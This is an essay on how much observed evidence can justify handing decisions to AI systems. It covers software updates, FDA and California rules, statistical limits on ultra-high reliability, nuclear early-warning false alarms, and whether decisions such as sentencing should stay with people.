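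Staff can also gradually weaken a system's safeguards. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. To get more aircraft through, operators might let it stray further from the centre line before a backup takes over. If no accident follows, the looser limit comes to seem safe, and they may loosen another. The record remains free of accidents while the risk rises above the level originally approved.

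### Windows longer than a model's life

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for October, about six months later. A company that accesses a model another way may face a different removal date, but six months is a useful figure to compare with the observation windows calculated earlier.

| Task | Observation window | Time left to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 18 minutes | Almost six months |
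| Refund requests that report an injury | 60 days | About four months |
| $200,000 transfers, 1,000 a day | 300 days | None |
| Loans, judged after a year | 55 weeks | None |

A model can't complete an observation period that is longer than its service life. The bank could avoid this problem with higher volume, since it would finish in 60 days if it sent 5,000 transfers a day, but the lender couldn't, because its loans would still take a year to judge.

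The lender could download a model, run it on its own computers and keep it unchanged for years, but it would miss later improvements, and its applicants would still change. If the lender does change models, it needs some way to carry evidence from one to the next.

### Restarting everything, or nothing

A full restart is the simplest policy and the easiest to defend after an accident. But if developers update the refund system every month, the 60-day window for injury reports never ends. The policy also gives managers a reason to leave faults alone. A shop could fix a fault in how the system handles burns in a day, but the fix would require another 60 days of checking.

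If frequent software changes each restarted the count, self-driving cars would not drive far enough between changes to show that their death rate is as low as that of human drivers. If Waymo changed its software once a month, for example, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would only show that the death rate was below about 16 times the human rate.

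Full carry-over treats all versions as one system. Suppose the old refund system handled 10,000 requests and the new one has handled 100, all without an error. Pooling these requests puts the error rate below 0.03%. But a new version that errs 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without an error, and the old version's 10,000 requests can't reveal the new version's errors. Similarly, Waymo's earlier miles could not have revealed any school-bus fault introduced by its August 2025 release.

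The risk from small updates also adds up. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the system worse, the chance that at least one of 20 updates does so is 18%.

### Letting the old record count in part

Zhao and colleagues found a compromise by extending their conservative method to two versions of a system. The assessor still states a confidence θ that the old version met its target, and adds a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. The method then finds the least favourable belief that fits both statements.

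Take the shop that was 90% confident that its system erred at most once in 10,000 cases, and that needed 830 clean cases to be 95% confident of less than one error in 1,000. It is now 99% confident that an update has done no harm. The least favourable belief divides the probability like this:

- 89% on both versions erring exactly once in 10,000 cases;
- 10% on both erring just over once in 1,000;
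- 1% on an old version that is almost perfect and a new one that errs just over once in 1,000.

Clean cases from either version are evidence against the 10% chance that both versions are bad. Only clean cases from the new version are evidence against the last 1%, so that small doubt determines most of the extra testing.

In symbols, let g be the target, b the error rate the shop wants to rule out, and a the best rate it considers possible. After m clean cases with the old version and n with the new one, the lowest confidence in the new version is

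W/(W + X + Y)

where

W = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − g)^(m+n)

X = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(m+n)

Y = (1 − φ)(1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n

If θ + φ is 1 or less, the lowest confidence is zero, whatever the record.

The table applies this to the shop after the old version has handled 830 cases without error, with the best possible error rate set at one in a million.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean cases needed from it |
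|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 95% | 910 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

Zhao and colleagues' figures for driverless cars follow the same pattern. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs no further miles when prior confidence that it is at least as safe is 100%, about 19 million when that confidence is 99%, and about 170 million when it is 80%.

Even when the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. The assessor began with 90% confidence in the old version's design but has only a comparison with the old version to support the new one, which is a weaker starting point. Zhao and colleagues say it may be unwise to discard what is known from the old miles and judge the new version alone, but that comparing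 the results with and without those miles can be informative.

The comparison helps the shop only if φ is above about 96%. Below that, the new version needs more than the 830 cases that a shop equally confident in a first version would need. It is hard to become that confident from past updates alone. By Laplace's rule of succession, a shop would need 98 earlier updates, none of them harmful, to be 99% confident that the next one will be harmless. At one update a month, that takes more than eight years, so most of the confidence has to come from comparing the two versions directly.

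The same formula applies when a system moves to a new place. If a car has driven safely in one city, φ is the assessor's confidence that a second city is no more dangerous for it.

### A record too good to be true

A longer clean record with the old version at first reduces how much observation the new version needs, but past a certain point the requirement rises again. In the next table, φ stays at 99% and only the length of the old record varies.

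| Clean cases with the old version | Clean cases needed from the new one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 950 |
| 830 | 240 |
| 1,150 to 15,600 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 1,580 |
| 100,000 | 9,280 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the later stage as "too good to be true". A system that errs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 100,000 right in a row, while an almost perfect one has a 90% chance. Such a record therefore makes it nearly certain that the old version was almost perfect. Under the least favourable belief, the old version can be almost perfect only if the new version is bad, so the lowest defensible confidence in the new version drops to 0.4% before it has handled a single case.

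Few managers would conclude that an update is almost certainly bad because the previous version was excellent. The result is this extreme because the assessor has specified so little. An assessor with good reason to be 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, even if the old one turned out to be almost perfect, could add that assumption and rule out the worst case. The result is still partly reasonable, because it is harder to believe that an update is no worse than the old version when the old version was excellent than when it was mediocre. An assessor should therefore revisit φ as the old version's record grows.

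The zeros in the middle of the table are equally suspect, because they would let a shop release a new version without any live cases, based on a 99% figure that someone may have guessed.

### Updates the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

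According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will come and whether software or people will carry them out;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with pass marks set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

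The current edition dates from August 2025, and the FDA's summary lists the same three elements. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this edition also explains when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

A plan can cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from another make of scanner, but it can't change the device's intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, not a general permission to improve the software. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new authorisation.

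This lets a manufacturer fix a weakness without starting over, which avoids the worst fault of a full restart. The protocol is a way to justify a high φ for each update, and how well it does so depends on the test data. The FDA wants test data that was not used in training, generally from several hospitals that did not supply the training data. Tests on stored cases still overstated the performance of the hospital warning systems described earlier, so a good protocol would add a silent trial on live patients.

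The FDA will also consider plans in which each hospital's copy adapts to local patients. This may improve care, but a hundred hospitals could end up with a hundred versions, and a clean record at one would be weaker evidence about the others.

Another FDA rule addresses the slow build-up of small changes. Some manufacturers gain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. Comparing with the original version is useful for every update. If each update may lower the share of cancers caught by one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could lower it from 95% to 85%. Requiring each version to stay within one point of the original would keep the share at 94% or higher.

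### What California counts as a change

California's rules for driverless cars concentrate on where and how the cars operate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must have its deployment permit amended before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation;
- drives on a new type of road;
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
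- enters a new area;
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- adds a make or model of vehicle;
- changes the days or hours of operation.

The company must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles for light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy commercial vehicles. A first permit for light vehicles requires 50,000 miles, so California in effect lets part of the earlier evidence carry over. However, 25,000 miles is even weaker evidence than the 50,000 required for a first permit.

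The list of changes that require an amendment does not include new software versions, so a company may be able to retrain its entire driving model without one, even though it needs one to start running its cars on Sundays. The speed rule also leaves a gap. A company with a limit of 25 miles per hour could raise it to 40 without an amendment, and a car at 40 has more than two and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 25. The company could not keep making such increases without an amendment, because the rule measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit.

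Adding software versions to the list would delay safety repairs, because every release would need 25,000 miles and an official review. The rules also oblige companies to update their software when safety requires it. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says that companies must refine the safety case throughout the system's life. The department can also immediately suspend the permit of a company that deploys functions it didn't disclose. But companies largely decide for themselves whether an update needs more testing, and the department may learn of a mistake only from collision and failure reports.

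For driverless testing, an approved modification restarts the permit's two-year term. The company gets more time before renewal and keeps all its evidence.

The FDA's approach handles changes to the model better than California's, which is stronger on changes to the setting. Neither takes effect when outsiders discover how to exploit a system, because the company hasn't changed anything.

### Testing one update at the refund desk

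Suppose the shop's supplier will retire the current model in three months and offers a replacement. The shop should change only the model at first and keep the same instructions and payment software. If the results then get worse, the new model is probably the cause.

The first test is to replay stored requests through both versions. The shop should include every past error, every injury report it has kept, known attempts at fraud and a random sample of ordinary requests. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the shop should run the important ones several times.

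Replay takes little human work because people need to judge only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose they differ on 60 of 5,000 yes-or-no decisions. Exactly one version is right in each of those 60 cases, and two clerks can settle them all in an afternoon. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would be right in 40 or more of the 60 less than 1% of the time.

The shop still has to read the 20 new errors. If they are all unnecessary refusals of small refunds, it can probably accept them. If three involve injury reports, it should reject the update or leave injury reports to the clerks, whatever the total number of errors. The replay can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

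Which parts of the old record survive depends on what changed.

| What changed | Record that lapses | Record that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All its judgements | Limits in ordinary code, such as the block on double refunds |
| An instruction about late parcels | Late parcels, and any kind where the replay shows different answers | Kinds where the answers stayed the same |
| The payment software | Whether the money reaches the right card | Decisions to pay or refuse |
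| The products on sale | Requests about the new products | Requests about the old ones |
| Fraudsters' methods | Resistance to fraud | Decisions on honest requests |

The parts of the system that did not change also need review. A block on double refunds still works after the model is replaced, but the new model may make mistakes that the block was not designed to catch.

Waiting for 300 new injury reports would take 60 days, but the shop can run the new version on 300 old ones in minutes. The old reports count fully only if they resemble future ones and the developers haven't used them to tune the new version. The shop should therefore keep some reports away from the developers and add new ones to that set after each update.

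Next, the new version should run in shadow mode on live requests while the old one keeps working. Two weeks would bring about 70 injury reports, too few to replace the 300 but enough to reveal a broken connection or an unexpected file format. The two versions can overlap only while the old model is available, so the shop has to start well before the retirement date.

After release, the shop needs rules for returning the system to supervised operation. Denney and Pai build theirs from a measurement, a threshold and an amount of exposure, such as no more than one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Counting rare accidents can be slow to reveal a problem, because an aircraft system three times as dangerous as its target would still stay within that limit about 20% of the time. So they also count failures of individual safeguards, such as a faulty vision system that doesn't switch off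 when it should.

The refund desk could use four triggers:

- The system misses an injury report. Clerks take back all injury reports at once.
- Clerks find seven or more errors in a daily audit of 200 random decisions. If the usual error rate is 1%, this happens by chance less than twice a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the audit catches it on the first day nearly nine times in ten.
- Answers to a fixed set of stored requests change overnight, beyond their normal variation, although the shop has released nothing. The supplier may have altered the model.
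- Many requests arrive with nearly the same wording, which may mean that a trick is spreading.

The daily audit would be slow to reveal a gradual rise from 1% to 2%, so the shop should also add up the errors over several weeks. Clerks should record why they overrule the system. California stopped collecting reports of every time a test driver switched off the automation, because the figures mixed precautionary and routine interventions with real failures, and now asks about takeovers that follow a malfunction.

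A trigger is useful only if someone can take over. California can order a company to put test drivers back in its cars, and it lifts the restriction once the company's data show that it has dealt with the problem. If a clerk needs two minutes per refund request, checking all 5,000 requests a day would take about 21 full-time clerks. A shop that no longer employs those clerks can still hand injury reports back to one clerk, but if a fault affected every kind of request, the shop would have to delay refunds or stop paying them.

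## Decisions too rare and too costly to validate by observation

After a faulty update, the refund desk can start its count again, because new requests arrive all day. For some decisions, nobody could finish the count even once. The argument that no observation window can justify handing over such a decision has four premises:

1. The tolerable error rate is extremely low.
2. Very few real cases occur.
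3. Nobody can show that simulated cases match real ones.
4. Earlier evidence is too weak to make up the difference.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. A drug manufacturer that decides on recalls twice a month would need 125 years to collect 3,000 cases of its own, but 125 similar manufacturers would supply as many in one year if they documented their decisions well. Real recall decisions are rare for one company but fairly common across the industry, so the argument may not apply to them.

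### A billion hours without a failure

The classic version of the argument concerns software in aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years with a system that just met it, there would be about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and the overall risk would be higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

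In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed.

| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
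|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system met the target would take about three times as long as the average wait for one failure at the target rate, with no failures in that time.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate λ, and an observer starts out considering every rate equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). At a given rate, the chance of another t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

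t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is 1/2, so a failure-free period gives only even odds that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. For a 95% chance of getting through the next period without a failure, the past failure-free period must have been 19 times as long.

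Strong prior confidence changes the result, but then nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only 1,000. With the simplest prior in their family of priors, this person must already believe before testing that the system has even odds of running for 999,000 hours without failure.

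Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the test workable either. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew as engineers removed faults, but total testing time grew faster. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

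### Why earlier evidence falls short

Engineers can build very reliable hardware by duplicating unreliable parts. Some hoped to do the same with software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together in only about three of every trillion runs.

The calculation depends entirely on independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

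Testing can't establish independence at the level required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Independent versions would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours, but a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure in either case. An engineer who concluded from that test that the versions were independent would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 1,000.

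A developer's good record helps only modestly, as with the supplier of refund systems. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Zhao and colleagues, whose method makes better use of prior confidence, also accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

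Extremely reliable systems are still possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand which systems will be that reliable. Aviation regulators responded by certifying software on the quality of its engineering, without asking for a probability of failure. That policy has a good record, but airliners build up experience with each flight, and regulators can ground the rest after even a terrible crash.

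Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their message still valid. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could validate software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. A protection system with a few lines of code may support a much stronger reliability claim than an air traffic control network. A large neural network is closer to the air traffic control network, because its developers can't check it line by line.

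### Rare decisions are quick to simulate

Butler and Finelli found an exception that is important for rare decisions. An aircraft's control software may process ten inputs a second, so it must handle a very large number correctly on each flight. A system that receives one input a month can be much less reliable on each input and still meet the same target per hour. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is as follows.

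| Inputs in real use | Test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The last row involves about 14 million simulated cases. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right. Even so, simulation can supply enough cases, so the argument now rests mainly on whether they match real ones.

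According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), test cases for an AI system must include all the important inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. This standard is demanding because nobody can count kinds of event that have never happened, whereas a shop can count its kinds of refund request. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for certifying when a system is safe to release, including against kinds of failure that testers have not seen. The procedure assumes that developers can draw repeated independent inputs and can tell whether each output contains a failure.

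Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the answers then limited confidence in the results. Their earlier paper suggests accounting for such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test is false. With this approach, if there is a 1 in 100 chance that a simulator leaves out something essential, no number of simulated cases can support a claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100.

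### A warning system that has never seen an attack

Nuclear attack warning fits all four premises better than almost any other task. Suppose an AI system decides whether incoming data show a nuclear attack, and would launch a retaliatory strike without a person's approval. It can raise a false alarm and start a war, or it can miss a real attack.

Shadow mode would provide real evidence about false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records that officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 98 a year. At that rate, a system in shadow mode would meet about 3,900 such events in 40 years. If it dismissed them all correctly, we could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 1,300 events.

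That would still permit a false alarm about every 13 years. If people accepted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch in a century, the system would need a clean record of about 300,000 years. More frequent events wouldn't shorten this, because each one is also another chance to launch by mistake.

The 40 years of observation would provide no evidence about missed attacks unless an attack came. If none came, a system that always answered "no attack" would have a perfect record. The rule of three would not apply, because it needs at least one relevant case.

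Designers could simulate millions of attacks, but they would have to guess what a real one looks like. An enemy might blind satellites, jam radars, or attack in a way chosen because the defender had not practised for it. The guess might be good, and simulation would certainly expose many faults, but nobody could check the miss rate it produced.

### What people did in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event in a memo to President Carter, attached to a note by White House aide William Odom (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior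 officers conferred and, by Brown's account, judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. Fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

Other accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown's memo is detailed and dates from the same month, which makes it more credible on the state of the forces, but he had reason to reassure the president.

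On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines so that they could escape if the attack was real. Officers at the command posts soon agreed that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

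The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference of senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered a standard precaution, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

A faulty chip in equipment that passed messages from NORAD to the other posts caused the alarm by randomly replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that engineers added software to catch any repeat. The fault came back on 6 June. The software failed to stop it and the crews started their engines again, but people dismissed the alarm, as they had the first time.

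It is uncertain which of these alarms reached the White House at night. A call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to phone the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently misled the satellites.

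Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both could be right, because bombers with running engines might have alarmed the Soviet Union even if nobody in Washington intended to use them.

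### Nobody has tested the people either

The strongest objection to keeping such a decision with people is that they have no record in real attacks either. Petrov and the officers of 1979 and 1980 all faced false alarms, so a person who disbelieved every warning would have done as well as they did. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

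The record on false alarms is longer but still provides limited reassurance. People have run missile warning systems for about 60 years without launching nuclear weapons by mistake. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record supports even odds of avoiding a mistaken launch for another 60 years, and a 95% chance of avoiding one for only about three. The formula ignores everything else known about how these systems work, but it would give the same odds for a machine with the same record.

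One reply is that people's failures are less alike than those of copies of an AI model. If three officers must each accept a warning before it goes further, and each would wrongly accept one false alarm in 100, all three would accept only one false alarm in a million if their errors were independent. Three copies of one AI model given the same data will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second and third add little protection.

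The officers' errors aren't fully independent, however, because the officers have had the same training, follow the same checklists and may be looking at the same screen. If one false alarm in 1,000 is convincing enough to fool anyone, adding officers can't reduce the share that fools them all to fewer than one in 1,000. In 1980 much of the protection came from separate data. Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's messages with what the satellites and one of the radars sent it directly, and software could make that comparison too.

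People are more likely to have an advantage in recognising faults that nobody planned for. No one had written a rule about random twos, but officers still saw that the numbers made no sense as an attack. The GAO wrote about false launch reports that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". A modern AI model might also have noticed the pattern, so this is a weaker reason to prefer people than it was when computers followed only fixed rules. It is still a reason, because nobody can list the strange patterns on which to test the model.

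Requiring several people to agree also makes them more likely to dismiss a real attack. If each of three officers would wrongly reject one real attack in ten, and their errors were independent, at least one would block the warning 27% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a missed warning. A country with submarines that would survive the attack can still retaliate later, but nobody can recall a missile launched in error.

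Another reply, mainly unrelated to reliability, is that people can be held responsible. This may make an officer more careful, but it doesn't show that the officer is more accurate, and a trial after a nuclear war would do little to repair the harm.

The most persuasive argument for keeping a person in the launch decision is that the person delays it. A person needs minutes to understand a warning, and more evidence arrives in that time. Satellites detect a launch first, and the radars that track long-range missiles should confirm it several minutes later. If a computer had launched missiles within a minute of the 1979 false alarm, it would have acted before officers finished checking the sensors.

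Software can also be programmed to wait, so the benefit of delay doesn't by itself justify requiring human judgement. But engineers can't easily shorten the delay from a required human decision in a later update. A military under pressure to respond faster could cut a programmed ten-minute wait to two minutes, and outsiders might never know.

Waiting is also dangerous if the attack is real. A missile from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner, so delay might mean losing missiles and command posts on the ground. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1979 memo in which Odom opposed launching missiles in response to electronic warnings. He considered the warning systems too unreliable and argued that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. If he was right about the targets, waiting would have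 done less harm than supporters of a fast launch assumed.

The objection is correct that nobody has validated human judgement for a real attack, but that isn't a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The machine's miss rate would be just as unknown, and changing the arrangement would add new ways to launch by mistake. Since neither has a measured advantage, the slower arrangement with more independent checks is safer, as long as a country can survive a missed warning.

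### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance.

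A policy statement in the annual US defence act of December 2024 says that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for launches by an autonomous system, but that Congress didn't pass it.

The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Neither the United States nor Russia supported it.

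The 2022 commitment includes the information that leads to a decision, while the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A country could keep to the 2024 statement and still let an AI system tell its president, with only a few minutes left to respond, that an attack had begun. The president would formally decide, but would have little chance to disagree with the system.

### Splitting the decision

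Much of nuclear warning is made up of frequent tasks with clear answers. Satellites must distinguish a rocket's heat from heat from other sources. Computers must work out where a missile is heading, and equipment must pass the result on without changing it. Only the judgement that a nuclear attack has begun and the choice of a response have no real cases to observe.

An AI system could earn trust on the frequent parts of the task. Besides the 147 possible threats, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences over the same 18 months, many of them about heat sources that turned out to be harmless. At that rate, 300 such events would occur in about six weeks. Harmless events test for false alarms, while real launches test whether the system misses missiles. In March 1980, for example, Soviet forces fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to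 threaten North America. If a country knows of 200 test and space launches a year, its system would observe 300 in 18 months, and detecting them all would indicate a miss rate below 1% for such launches.

A real attack could still differ from those launches, with hundreds of missiles at once and jammed sensors. The record would therefore support letting the system filter out harmless heat sources and point officers to unusual ones, but not letting it declare an attack.

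Validating the parts also leaves the connections between them untested. In June 1980, NORAD sent out false warnings of a missile attack even though its sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working. The fault was in the equipment that carried the results to other command posts, and NORAD had no display of what that equipment was sending. Engineers later added a display and checks that each message matched the data behind it. Anyone who splits a decision into parts has to test the links between them as carefully as the parts themselves.

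Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who decide how to respond. This separation would also be useful with AI. A system that assesses warnings should show officers the raw sensor data beside its conclusion, and officers should sometimes have to reach a view before they see that conclusion. Otherwise automation bias could lead officers to defer to the system, which would then in effect be making decisions when it had been validated only as an assistant.

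Less extreme decisions are easier to split. If the drug manufacturer makes 20 batches a day, a system that looks for abnormal laboratory results would check 3,000 batches in 150 days. People would still decide on recalls, but the system could alert them to suspect batches sooner.

Engineers can also lower the reliability that a decision requires. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A station that needed more protection had to have a separate safety system as well. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure could support a rate of one failure in 10,000, and running that many tests is feasible. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent is to keep forces that can survive an attack, so that no one has to launch because of a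 warning alone.

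## Decisions kept for people whatever the record shows

Suppose an AI judge has passed a million sentences, and people have checked them all and found them correct. Suppose too that the cases were independent, that future cases will resemble them, and that nobody will change the software. By the rule of three, the judge's error rate is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. In a country that passes 100,000 sentences a year, that is at most about one wrong sentence every three years. Observing another million correct sentences would not change the mind of someone who still objects to the AI judge.

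Asking what record would change an objector's mind about AI sentencing helps to separate doubts about reliability from other objections. If a long enough record would do so, the doubt is about reliability, and observation could in principle settle it. If no record would be enough, the objector wants sentencing to be a reserved decision, meaning one that law or policy keeps for a person however well the system performs.

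Some people will reject the example because they doubt that anyone could check whether a prison sentence is right. Whether a man burgled a house is a matter of fact, but nobody can look up whether he deserves 14 months or 18. Checking could only mean that, say, a panel of experienced judges agreed with each sentence. This is a serious problem for validating a real sentencing system, but four other arguments apply even if every sentence was right.

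### Human understanding

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. *The Limits of Computation* traces how his reflections on ELIZA contributed to his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers.

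Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. But in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks" even though they might sometimes reach correct decisions, so a perfect record would not have changed his mind.

He argues that judging another person takes an understanding that comes from living a human life, with a childhood, fears and losses, and that a computer has not lived one. He concludes that a judgement made without that understanding is unacceptable, even if a wise judge would have reached the same one.

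Most of the disagreement is about the last step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer. If understanding matters because it leads to better sentences, the AI judge's record shows that it can sentence well without whatever understanding it lacks. If understanding matters for its own sake, Weizenbaum's defenders have to explain what a defendant loses by getting the right sentence from a machine, and why a human judge who reads sentences off a chart without thinking about the defendant is any better.

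In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) suggested that even AI researchers who did not share Weizenbaum's alarm could use his book to sharpen their moral criteria. Such criteria are hard to state. Deciding on a refund for a lamp requires almost no understanding of the person's life and deciding on a prison sentence requires a great deal, but it is much less clear how much a prescription renewal requires.

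Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more cautiously that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. They are replying to people who think human judgement is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it. Their argument has little force against the perfect judge, since a system that ignored such considerations would have handed down some wrong sentences. It is much stronger against real systems, whose developers usually measure success by whatever the data record.

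### Someone to answer for the result

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The argument of Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, runs roughly as follows:

1. In a just war, there must be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. The designers are not responsible for the weapon's choices, because they built it to make its own.
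3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer could not predict or control those choices.
4. Holding the machine responsible is meaningless, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but argue that a person of high enough standing could accept the responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A defence minister, for example, might accept responsibility for everything a weapon does, including what she cannot foresee.

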